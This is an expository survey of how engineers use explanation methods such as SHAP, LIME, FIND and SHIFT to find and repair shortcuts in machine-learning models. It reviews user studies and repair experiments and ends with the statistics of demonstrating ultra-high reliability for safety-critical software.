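Participants did better when a program chose the posts for them than when they saw random ones. The program gives each word an importance, which is the square root of its total weight across all the explanations. It then repeatedly picks the post whose not-yet-shown words have the highest total importance. Suppose an author's name has a weight of 1 in nine explanations and another word has a weight of 1 in a single explanation. Their importances are 3 and 1, so the program shows the name first, and after that the name no longer counts toward choosing other posts. An engineer with time for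 only a few explanations could choose them the same way.

The participants knew they had to choose between two classifiers. An engineer usually has the harder task of deciding whether a single model is good enough.

### Data scientists and planted data problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave data scientists this harder task. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often met at work, then built these problems into 1994 census data, along with a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven participants each received the data, a trained model and a tool. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which makes its prediction by adding up a separate curve for each feature. A user can plot each curve to see exactly how that feature affects the prediction.

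One planted problem imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The researchers replaced the age of 10 percent of the people with high incomes with 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. The researchers directed participants to the right column by asking about the relationship between age and income, but only 4 of the 11 identified the problem. The table gives the results for all six problems.

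| Problem | How participants encountered it | Identified by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for some high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four ranges | 3 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
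| Learning from a few errors | A request for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The last two rows differ because the researchers raised the issue themselves. In the first four rows, participants had to notice a fault in the data, and they did so in 11 of 44 cases.

A correct explanation can mislead someone who doesn't know how the tool works. Shapley values divide credit between features that carry the same information, as they did with snow and pointed ears in the wolf example, so each education column can look less important than education really is.

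All 11 participants had a tool, so the experiment doesn't show how many problems they would have found without one. A plain chart of the ages might also have revealed the unusual number of 38-year-olds.

More seriously, Kaur and colleagues concluded from this study and a survey of 197 data scientists that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, even after standard tutorials. Some trusted a tool partly because it was publicly available. Participants also tended to favour deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

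Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, found a similar mismatch in a less experienced group. He asked 21 people, 14 of them computer-science students, to use LIME and SHAP to check whether a model of Californian house prices worked as intended. Each participant saw one version of the data with planted faults and one without. In the faulty version, Weber had replaced the income figures in a quarter of the records that had high house values, and swapped the names of the longitude and number-of-households columns.

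Longitude is one of the most important features for predicting these house prices. After the swap, the explanations showed it as unimportant, while latitude remained important. A careful reader might have wondered why latitude mattered so much more than longitude. But only two participants found one of the faults using SHAP, and only one did so using LIME. Overall, the participants still found the explanations plausible, felt they understood the model and had confidence in it.

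Weber notes that LIME and SHAP are not dedicated debugging tools and that many of his participants were beginners. In a separate survey, he found that half of the more experienced developers saw at least some benefit in using the two tools to find faults, while the less experienced ones were uncertain or sceptical. He suggests that experienced users may already know what to look for and use the tools to confirm it. This fits the 200-person study of planted tags, in which only participants who were given both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model.

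### Looking for faults in a bird classifier

Developers did better when they could search through several kinds of information. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would examine an image classifier. They used the answers to design an interactive tool, then ran 18 user studies in which practitioners used it to look for faults in a bird-species classifier.

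The researchers give the example of a classifier that recognises a gila woodpecker by the cactus it is standing on. A heat map can highlight the cactus in one picture, but a developer needs to know whether this happens in others. The interviewees typically formed a hypothesis from one picture and checked it against more. Some asked for summaries, such as the share of woodpecker pictures in which the classifier had relied on a cactus. The tool therefore combined heat maps with written descriptions. It let users compare pictures, search for a particular feature, and see how often answers based on that feature were right.

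Two-thirds of the participants identified faults, using visual and textual explanations in no fixed order. But participants sometimes misread explanations and settled on the wrong fault because they were looking to confirm what they already believed. Editing the cactus out of the pictures, as in the sofa test, could expose some of these mistakes.

The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much the explanations contributed. Balayn and colleagues built the tool to explore possible uses. It gave participants performance figures and access to the data as well as explanations, so someone browsing the woodpecker pictures might have noticed the cactuses without a heat map.

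### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

To measure what explanations add, researchers need to compare people who see a model's output and explanations with people who see only the same model's output. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with professional fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The analysts judge individual orders rather than repair the model, but they too could benefit from explanations that show when the model is wrong.

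The analysts review orders for a large online merchant. Its model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant approves about 82 percent of orders automatically because their scores are low, and rejects about 3 percent because their scores are high. Analysts review orders with scores from 500 to 617, and a few others that rules flag.

Jesus and colleagues had tested explanations with three of these analysts in 2021 and reported that accuracy improved. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same analysts orders they had not seen and made the conditions more realistic. They lowered the share of fraudulent orders from half to 15 percent, the actual rate. They also let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of having to approve or reject it. Each condition included 500 orders, up from 200 or 300. As a control, the researchers added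 fake explanations, some with randomly chosen features and some with irrelevant details such as the seconds in an order's timestamp.

Their other major change was to measure lost money instead of accuracy. With the values they chose for the merchant's costs, the loss is

regret = (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of rejected legitimate orders) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

The researchers counted an approved legitimate order at four times its value because they expected the customer to spend three times as much again in future. They assumed that rejecting the order carried a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the future purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. An approved fraudulent order costs three times its value because the merchant loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays charges, and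 may attract more fraud. Approving a fraudulent $500 order therefore costs $1,500 and rejecting a legitimate $20 order costs $16, although each counts as one error when measuring accuracy.

The model in the experiment was built from decision trees, and two of the explanation methods, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, calculate attributions for models of this kind. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest scores.

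| What the analysts saw | Regret (percent) | Accuracy (percent) | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 51.3 |
| The same with TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 |
| The same with LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 57.7 |
| The same with random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 56.3 |
| The same with irrelevant details | 9.7 | 81.2 | 62.2 |

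The fraud score saved the analysts almost 30 seconds per order. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Even so, the share of decisions that analysts said they were sure about rose by more than 10 percentage points with real explanations. With the fake explanations, the analysts made about equally good decisions but felt less confident.

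Because the researchers changed several conditions at once, they can't say which change reversed the earlier result. The new measure, regret, can't be the only cause, because the explanations didn't improve accuracy either. Other possible explanations are the realistic share of fraud, the option to escalate, and that the earlier result, from a smaller sample of orders, was partly chance. The new measure did matter when the researchers judged the fraud score on its own. The score raised accuracy by almost 6 percentage points but hardly changed regret, because it mainly reduced wrongly rejected orders, which cost the merchant less than approved frauds.

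The experiment had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order. By the time they reached the fake explanations, which highlighted random features, they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. This could explain why they took less time with random features than with TreeSHAP. The analysts also had no feedback during the experiment, whereas at work they learn from their results. Afterwards, they asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions. Such explanations might work better.

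### What practitioners want from explanations

Interviews and surveys give a more favourable picture. In interviews published by Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, engineers mainly used explanation tools to debug and develop models, according to *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026). Balayn and colleagues report that the developers of vision models in those interviews mentioned only heat maps, which they used to understand wrong answers and find spurious features. The interviews took place before chatbots became common.

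For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people from companies and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. All had worked with language models or other language-processing systems. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's answers to users and clients. Several wanted to find out why a model had made unexpected decisions, for example in machine translation, so they could improve it. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME.

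Only four of the 15 interviewees considered their methods sufficient for their goals. Interviewees complained that they had no agreed way to judge the quality of an explanation, that calculations were slow, and that nobody maintained some of the software. Their usual methods were impractical for the largest language models. An engineer may also lack the knowledge to recognise a strange explanation, such as one showing that a model of medical texts relies on the wrong symptom.

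The survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, published in July 2026, had more positive results. Respondents described a recent project and could name several goals for it. Among them, 52.9 percent wanted to debug or improve a model, 58.8 percent wanted to understand patterns in data, and 58.8 percent wanted to increase trust. Only 8.8 percent mentioned compliance with regulations. When asked how far the explanations had helped them reach their goals, 44.1 percent answered "significantly", 32.4 percent "moderately" and 14.7 percent "slightly". One person said they had not helped at all, and two said the question did not apply.

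The survey doesn't break these ratings down by goal, so a respondent who wanted both to fix a model and to reassure a client may have managed only to reassure the client. Of the respondents, 70.6 percent worked in universities, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. A method can be helpful but insufficient, so the high ratings don't necessarily contradict the dissatisfaction in the 2025 interviews.

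### What self-reports can show

People can usually say which tools they use, what they want from them, and what gets in the way. They are less able to judge how well the tools work, because they can't report faults they missed and may count a false alarm as a success. Weber's participants were satisfied although almost none found a planted fault, and the fraud analysts felt more certain without making better decisions. If 76 percent of survey respondents say explanations helped at least moderately, we still don't know whether their tools find most faults or very few.

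The way respondents checked their explanations is another reason for caution. Fifteen of the 34 compared them with expert knowledge, and five did not check them but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. But a heat map that contradicts an expert may be evidence of a fault in the model, as with the tumour detector in the first section, and judging explanations in these ways could lead someone to discard that evidence. Only 12 respondents used a quantitative measure, and 15 said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

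The experiments may also underestimate what engineers can do. Participants usually had a short session with someone else's model, whereas an engineer at work knows her data and can spend a week on a suspicious result. She can also edit inputs and retrain the model to test her suspicions. Some survey respondents may have succeeded this way. To find out, researchers would have to record what engineers suspected and tested, then look for faults the engineers missed.

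### How news-recommendation engineers debug

Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. The organisations use systems that suggest articles to readers, and seven of the nine personalise these suggestions. By the criteria in the first section, this is mostly a low-stakes use, because a reader can ignore a poor suggestion and engineers can change the system the same day.

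No participant reported that their organisation used explainability algorithms for any purpose, though one thought that engineers in the team probably used feature attribution. The fifteen participants can't know everything their colleagues do, but their answers suggest that such tools are not a standard part of the work.

Most of the debugging was manual and unsystematic. Some engineers picked a few users and checked what the system recommended to them. Others looked at what a user had read before and what similar users had read. Several examined maps of article embeddings, the numbers that represent each text, to see which articles the system treated as similar. One engineer found that sports articles formed a clear group while most other subjects were scattered. The same engineer had tried a chatbot for debugging and found that its mistakes wasted more time than it saved.

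The participants had more pressing problems than explaining their models. They complained most often about data and infrastructure, and some teams were short of staff or computing power. One data-science team had four people and no specialist in recommendation. An engineer in these conditions may reasonably prefer a quick look at the outputs to a method she would first have to install, learn and check.

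Some faults are visible in the outputs, and engineers can prevent them without changing the model. At one news organisation, the system recommended an article about Holocaust Memorial Day alongside one about arson attacks at a synagogue, and editors said this might be inappropriate. The system matched articles by content, so the reason for the link is fairly obvious. News organisations often handle sensitive subjects with explicit rules, such as a ban on recommending certain topics together.

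Other faults are harder to see because no single recommendation is wrong. A system might gradually offer readers a narrower range of subjects, and a heat map for one recommendation would not reveal this. Some organisations use dashboards that measure the diversity of recommendations and how much of the available news they cover. A member of one product team said that these dashboards could show colleagues when the system was not doing what they had asked. Using only the system's outputs, the dashboards can measure its average behaviour, which matters most in a low-stakes setting.

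## Experiments on repairing a model through its explanations

Suppose heat maps and edited pictures have convinced an engineer that a photo tagger recognises wolves by the snow around them. To remove the fault, she can change the training data, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. She can keep the data and change the training objective to penalise the network for responding to snow. She can switch off the internal features that respond to snow. Or she can leave the network as it is and add a rule to its output, such as showing "wolf" for a snowy picture only if the score is above 0.95.

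The output rule takes an afternoon, but it can only withhold tags, so the network still fails to recognise wolves on grass. The other repairs change what the network learns or which parts of it affect the answer. Researchers have tested them mostly on shortcuts they planted or already knew about.

### Why an ordinary test can reject a good repair

Suppose the network labels a picture "wolf" if it shows snow and "dog" if it doesn't. It labels 95 percent of the ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 50 percent of those in a second test set, where snow is equally common with wolves and dogs. After the engineer repairs the network, it labels 90 percent of the pictures in each set correctly.

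On 1,000 ordinary pictures, the old network makes 50 mistakes and the repaired one makes 100, so an engineer who chooses the model with the higher score on these pictures will discard the repaired one. On 1,000 pictures from the second set, the old network makes 500 mistakes and the repaired one again makes 100. If a fraction q of users' pictures resemble the second set, the old network's accuracy is 95 − 45q percent, which is below the repaired network's 90 percent when q is greater than 1/9.

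Keeping the old network can therefore be reasonable in a low-stakes setting if conditions stay the same. But all 50 of its mistakes are on wolves without snow and dogs in snow, and it mislabels every such picture. The owner of a husky in northern Norway would see the wrong tag all winter. So researchers who test repairs often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the model handles worst. Here it is 0 percent for the old network and, if the remaining mistakes are spread evenly, 90 percent for the repaired one.

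The engineer can build the second test set only if she knows about the snow, so it tests for what Adebayo and colleagues call a known spurious signal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the related criticism that tests of published repairs mainly confirm that a model avoids a particular shortcut, without checking that it now relies on features relevant to the task.

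### Penalising a network for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the repair into the training objective. A person marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and training then minimises

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual measure of error. Here yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that class.

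The second term contains the explanation. Aₙ_d is 1 if the person has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how the network's log-probabilities change with that feature, and squaring it penalises a change in either direction. The third term keeps the parameters θ small, a common precaution against overfitting.

Suppose λ₁ is 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, and one marked pixel has a gradient of 0.01. The penalty is 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, about the same as the error term for a picture when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the two terms are similar in size. Choosing it by accuracy on held-out data, as engineers usually do with such settings, would be a mistake because held-out data with the same shortcut would favour a weak penalty. If λ₁ is far too large, the network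 ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

The method penalises gradients on irrelevant features but does not reward gradients on relevant ones. This is because a network that makes a confident prediction can have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be.

To test the penalty, the researchers added a small grey square to one corner of each picture in a collection of handwritten digits. In the training pictures the square's shade depended on the digit, which gave the network a shortcut, and in the test pictures the shade was random. A network trained on the original digits had a test accuracy of 96 percent. A network trained with the squares scored 99.6 percent on the training pictures but 55 percent on the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned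 to the original level.

Because gradients describe only small changes, a network could in principle satisfy the penalty and still give different answers for very different shades of grey. The random shades in the test pictures would have exposed this, so the recovered accuracy is better evidence of the repair than the small gradients are.

It may not be necessary to mark every training example, which would be a lot of work. On an artificial set of tiny coloured pictures, 50 marked examples, about 0.2 percent of the data, were enough to make the network switch consistently from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of them.

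Ross and colleagues also tried to do without the marks. They trained a network, then trained another with whatever the first had relied on most treated as irrelevant. They repeated this to get several models that an expert could compare. With the digits, the second network relied so little on the squares that it recovered the original accuracy. In some cases, later networks began relying on the squares again, so someone would still have to choose the right network.

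### Adding a person to the training loop

Marking irrelevant features before training works only if someone can list them. In explanatory interactive learning, a person instead corrects the model's explanations while it is learning. Teso and Kersting published one version, CAIPI, in 2019 (described in *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020). Schramowski and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks in 2020.

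In each round, CAIPI selects an unlabelled example and shows the user the model's prediction for it with a LIME explanation. The user removes any irrelevant features from the explanation. A program then turns the correction into extra training examples and retrains the model. For example, if the user removes the snow from the explanation for a picture of a wolf, the program could add copies of the picture with grass, sand or random noise in place of the snow, all labelled "wolf".

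LIME's developers had used a simpler procedure in 2016. In each of three rounds, they showed people explanations of a text classifier, asked them to remove irrelevant words from the training data, and retrained the classifier.

These loops can deal with a shortcut that nobody listed beforehand, but only if it appears in an explanation and the user recognises it as irrelevant. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues add that corrections to individual predictions can together make the model worse overall, and that they don't fix problems outside the examples being corrected. In their method, FIND, people judge the features the network has learned.

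### Switching off features of a text classifier

FIND works on networks that first turn a text into a list of feature values and then combine these values with weights to score each class. The networks in the experiments had 30 features. For each one, a program collected the phrases in the training texts that activated it most and drew them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suggested, if any. If the majority disagreed with the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off. They then retrained the last layer on the original data without it. The modified output is

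p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

where f holds the feature values, W the weights and b a constant for each class. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Q is a table of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights one by one, so a column of zeros removes a feature.

One experiment used the old internet posts about Christianity and atheism, where authors' names predict the label. Based on the crowd's answers, the researchers switched off an average of 14.33 of the 30 features. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. As with the snow, researchers who tested only on held-out data would have rejected this repair.

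In another experiment, the network classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. It tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off about 11 features reduced a measure of the disparity between the sexes from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which the crowd had reasonably judged relevant to the occupation. One annotator then switched off every feature with prominent gendered words, which reduced the bias further. Macro F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

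The same procedure failed on a classifier for abusive language that tended to treat texts about women as abusive. The researchers switched off 12 features based on the crowd's answers, and the gender bias increased. Some of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Switching off all 18 features that involved gendered words reduced most of the bias measures, but macro F1 dropped by 4 percent on the original collection and 1 percent on another.

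People understood the word clouds well enough to sort the features, but a single feature could contain both the fault and something useful. Large models are also harder to repair this way because someone has to look at every feature, and BERT-base, a widely used language model at the time, has 768 of them before its last layer.

### Removing latents with SHIFT

Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce the problem of mixed features by splitting activations into narrower latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used them in a repair method called SHIFT. They tested it on a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, that had to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so no example could indicate which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn.

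A program first uses integrated gradients with ten points to estimate how much setting each latent to zero would change the classifier's output. This is slower than using a single gradient but more accurate in the network's early layers. A person then inspects the latents with large effects and removes those unrelated to the task, such as those that detect feminine pronouns, an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). The person doesn't have to label any new biographies.

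The researchers tested the resulting classifiers on balanced data, where gender did not predict the profession. The second column of the table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, and the ideal value is 50 percent. The oracle is a reference classifier trained on balanced data.

| Classifier | Profession right (percent) | Answer matches gender (percent) | Worst group (percent) |
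|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Neurons removed instead of latents | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

If the four groups in the balanced data are equally large, the first two columns also show that the repair reduced accuracy for some people. The original classifier correctly classified about 99 percent of people whose gender fitted the pattern in the training data and about 24 percent of the others. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were about 95 and 91 percent. An ordinary held-out set would have contained only people who fitted the pattern, so testing on it would have shown the four-point loss but not the gain for the others.

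This is strong evidence that a person can repair a classifier by judging its latents, without examples that separate the shortcut from the task, but weaker evidence that this works for shortcuts nobody suspects. Marks and colleagues had chosen gender as the shortcut, and most readers would recognise a latent for feminine pronouns as irrelevant to a profession. A latent for the writing style of one website would be easier to overlook. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations, and part of a shortcut could remain there.

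### When one shortcut replaces another

A repaired model may still rely on other shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a collection of pictures called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car, a background and a second object, and the task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background matches the car in 95 percent of cases, and so does the second object. For example, a city car usually appears with an alley and a fire hydrant. Both match in 90.25 percent of the pictures and neither matches in only 0.25 percent, so a network can label most of them correctly without learning about the car.

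Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects performance on the rare pictures where both clues mislead, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy dropped when only the background or only the object was misleading. They report that many repair methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other.

They also discovered a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and heat maps of a standard network, ResNet-50, highlighted it. Pasting a similar watermark onto every test picture lowered the network's overall accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Larger networks and more training data often reduced the drop, but every model still lost some accuracy.

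One of these models was a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, a known remedy for relying too much on texture. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for the standard network. But its overall accuracy, which started lower, fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network. The remedy therefore seems to have increased reliance on the watermark by the first measure, but not by the second.

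Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation that doesn't require the second shortcut to become stronger. In his simplified linear model, each clue adds to the score if it points to the right label and subtracts from it if it doesn't, and the model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the weights are 2 for a bird's own features, 4 for the background and 3 for a watermark. If only the watermark misleads, the total is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, and the model is right. If a repair then removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the model is wrong. The watermark's weight is still 3, but the background no longer offsets it.

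For pictures where both clues mislead, the same repair raises the total from −5 to −1, which is still wrong but closer to right. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. The engineer doesn't always have to remove every shortcut. If the watermark's weight were 1, removing the background alone would be enough, because 2 is more than 1.

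He tested this on photographs of land and water birds with planted backgrounds and watermarks. To remove a shortcut, he trained the network on pictures in which he had changed it at random. Removing the background shortcut reduced accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut reduced accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent when he removed the background shortcut, to 85.8 percent when he removed the watermark shortcut, and to 98.2 percent when he removed both.

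The side effects can be much larger. In another experiment with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi removed four, and accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. An engineer who tests a repair only on pictures with the shortcut she removed would not see this loss. The work is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used AI tools for much of the theory, code and experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

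### Repairs that depend on generated edits

Alavi had assembled the pictures from parts, so he could change the backgrounds exactly. An engineer with ordinary photographs would need an image editor, which can leave the background unchanged or damage the animal. In the bird experiment, he deliberately included some bad edits that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. When these made up 5 percent of the edits and he was removing only the background shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. It is therefore worth checking a sample of edits before training. In his experiment, a check of 50 of the deliberately bad edits identified all 50 as bad.

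He also tried to automate the whole repair. A program compares pictures that the network gets wrong or classifies with low confidence with pictures it gets right with high confidence. Other AI models describe the differences, suggest possible shortcuts and edit the pictures to change those shortcuts. The program keeps the suggested shortcuts whose edits affect the network's output more than control edits do, and then retrains the network on edited pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on standard datasets. It also includes ShortcutProbe, a method from 2025, and GroupDRO, an older method that needs a shortcut label for every training picture.

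| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| Automated repair, exact edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | not available | not available | not available |
| Automated repair, generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |

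With exact edits, the automated repair outperformed GroupDRO without the labels that GroupDRO needs. With generated edits, it helped on four of the five collections but was usually much less effective. The program often identified the right shortcut, but only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. ShortcutProbe did much better on CelebA, a collection of faces, but did not help on Spawrious, so neither method is a safe default.

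Alavi also found that, on the bird photographs, retraining only the last layer worked almost as well as retraining the whole network, with a worst-group accuracy of 95.7 percent compared with 98.2. That network had first learned general features from ImageNet. Retraining the last layer reached only 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 for full retraining, for a network trained from scratch on pictures with four shortcuts, which had never properly learned to recognise the animals. Methods like FIND and SHIFT would face the same difficulty, because switching off the wrong features helps only if the network also has the right ones.

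### What a debugging claim has to risk

A successful repair doesn't prove that the engineer's explanation was right, because retraining changes many things at once. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that a debugging claim must be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong. It requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure.

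The claim "the tagger seems to look at snow" is too vague to be proven wrong. The engineer could instead claim that removing one particular latent will raise accuracy on wolves without snow from 5 percent to at least 60 percent, and will change accuracy on other animals by no more than 2 points. If either prediction fails, she has to revise or abandon the claim.

According to the paper, many current explanations of internal features do not meet this standard. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the change may work on some inputs but not on similar ones. Several features may also appear to cause the same behaviour. The paper cites evidence from 2025 that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs.

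The position paper also presents evidence that casts doubt on the stability of sparse autoencoder latents. It cites Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that a refusal feature identified in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. However, the position paper also mentions some evidence that autoencoders trained on different models find similar concepts and patterns of organisation. It describes successful repairs too, including one in which researchers improved a model's code by strengthening latents related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

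The SHIFT experiment has the required criterion of failure, because worst-group accuracy on balanced data could have stayed low. But an engineer who trained a second autoencoder might get different latents to judge, and the table doesn't show whether her classifier would be as good. FIND's experiment with abusive language shows why the criterion matters. The crowd's repair made gender bias worse, and the researchers could see this because they measured the bias.

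Instability is a bigger problem for the explanation than for a tested repair. If an engineer removes a few latents and her photo tagger then recognises wolves on grass, she can use the repaired tagger even if another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently. But she can't assume that the same latents will be useful after she retrains the tagger, or that removing them will have the same effect on pictures unlike those she tested.

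## Why high-criticality systems ask for more than debugging

An engineer who has repaired her photo tagger and found no errors on a thousand new pictures can reasonably release it. If a fault remains, users will run into it and she can fix it in the next version. For a pedestrian detector, the same result would be very weak evidence of safety.

### How many cases it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault shows up in a share p of inputs, and the engineer inspects n inputs chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them shows the fault is

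1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of inputs that show the fault | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996 percent | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 percent | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 percent | about 30 million |

The formula assumes that she recognises the fault whenever it appears. If she recognises it only half the time, p is effectively halved, and the 9.5 percent falls to 4.9 percent. Half may be optimistic, since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment noticed data faults unprompted in only 11 of 44 cases.

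Explanations can make a fault visible in more inputs. Someone who looked only at the horse classifier's wrong answers could easily have missed the source tag, but heat maps also highlighted it in pictures that the classifier got right. This works only if the signal behind the fault occurs in ordinary inputs. If a detector fails only when a low sun shines behind a person in a wheelchair, heat maps of other scenes may not reveal the fault, and the engineer still has to wait for that scene.

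By the same formula, if n independent trials produce no failure, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/n. A thousand pictures without a failure therefore show, at that confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. At 30 frames per second, a detector with that rate would fail on a frame about every 11 seconds. A single bad frame may be harmless because the next may correct it, but successive frames are nearly identical, so errors tend to come in runs. For the same reason, a million frames from one drive provide far less evidence than a million independent trials.

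### Testing for a billion hours

A commonly quoted limit for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this demand is not extravagant. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

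By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to support this claim with 95 percent confidence. One copy of the system would have to run continuously for about 342,000 years, and a thousand copies would need about 342 years. If a single failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. On average, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years before the first failure. If the system processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in a mission, so the permitted failure probability per input is 10⁻⁹/360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

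Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should expect after a clean test if she starts with no opinion about the failure rate. On their assumptions, after t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 99 percent chance of completing a ten-hour flight. An observer can be much more confident than this only if she was already very confident before the test, and she needs a scientific basis for that earlier confidence.

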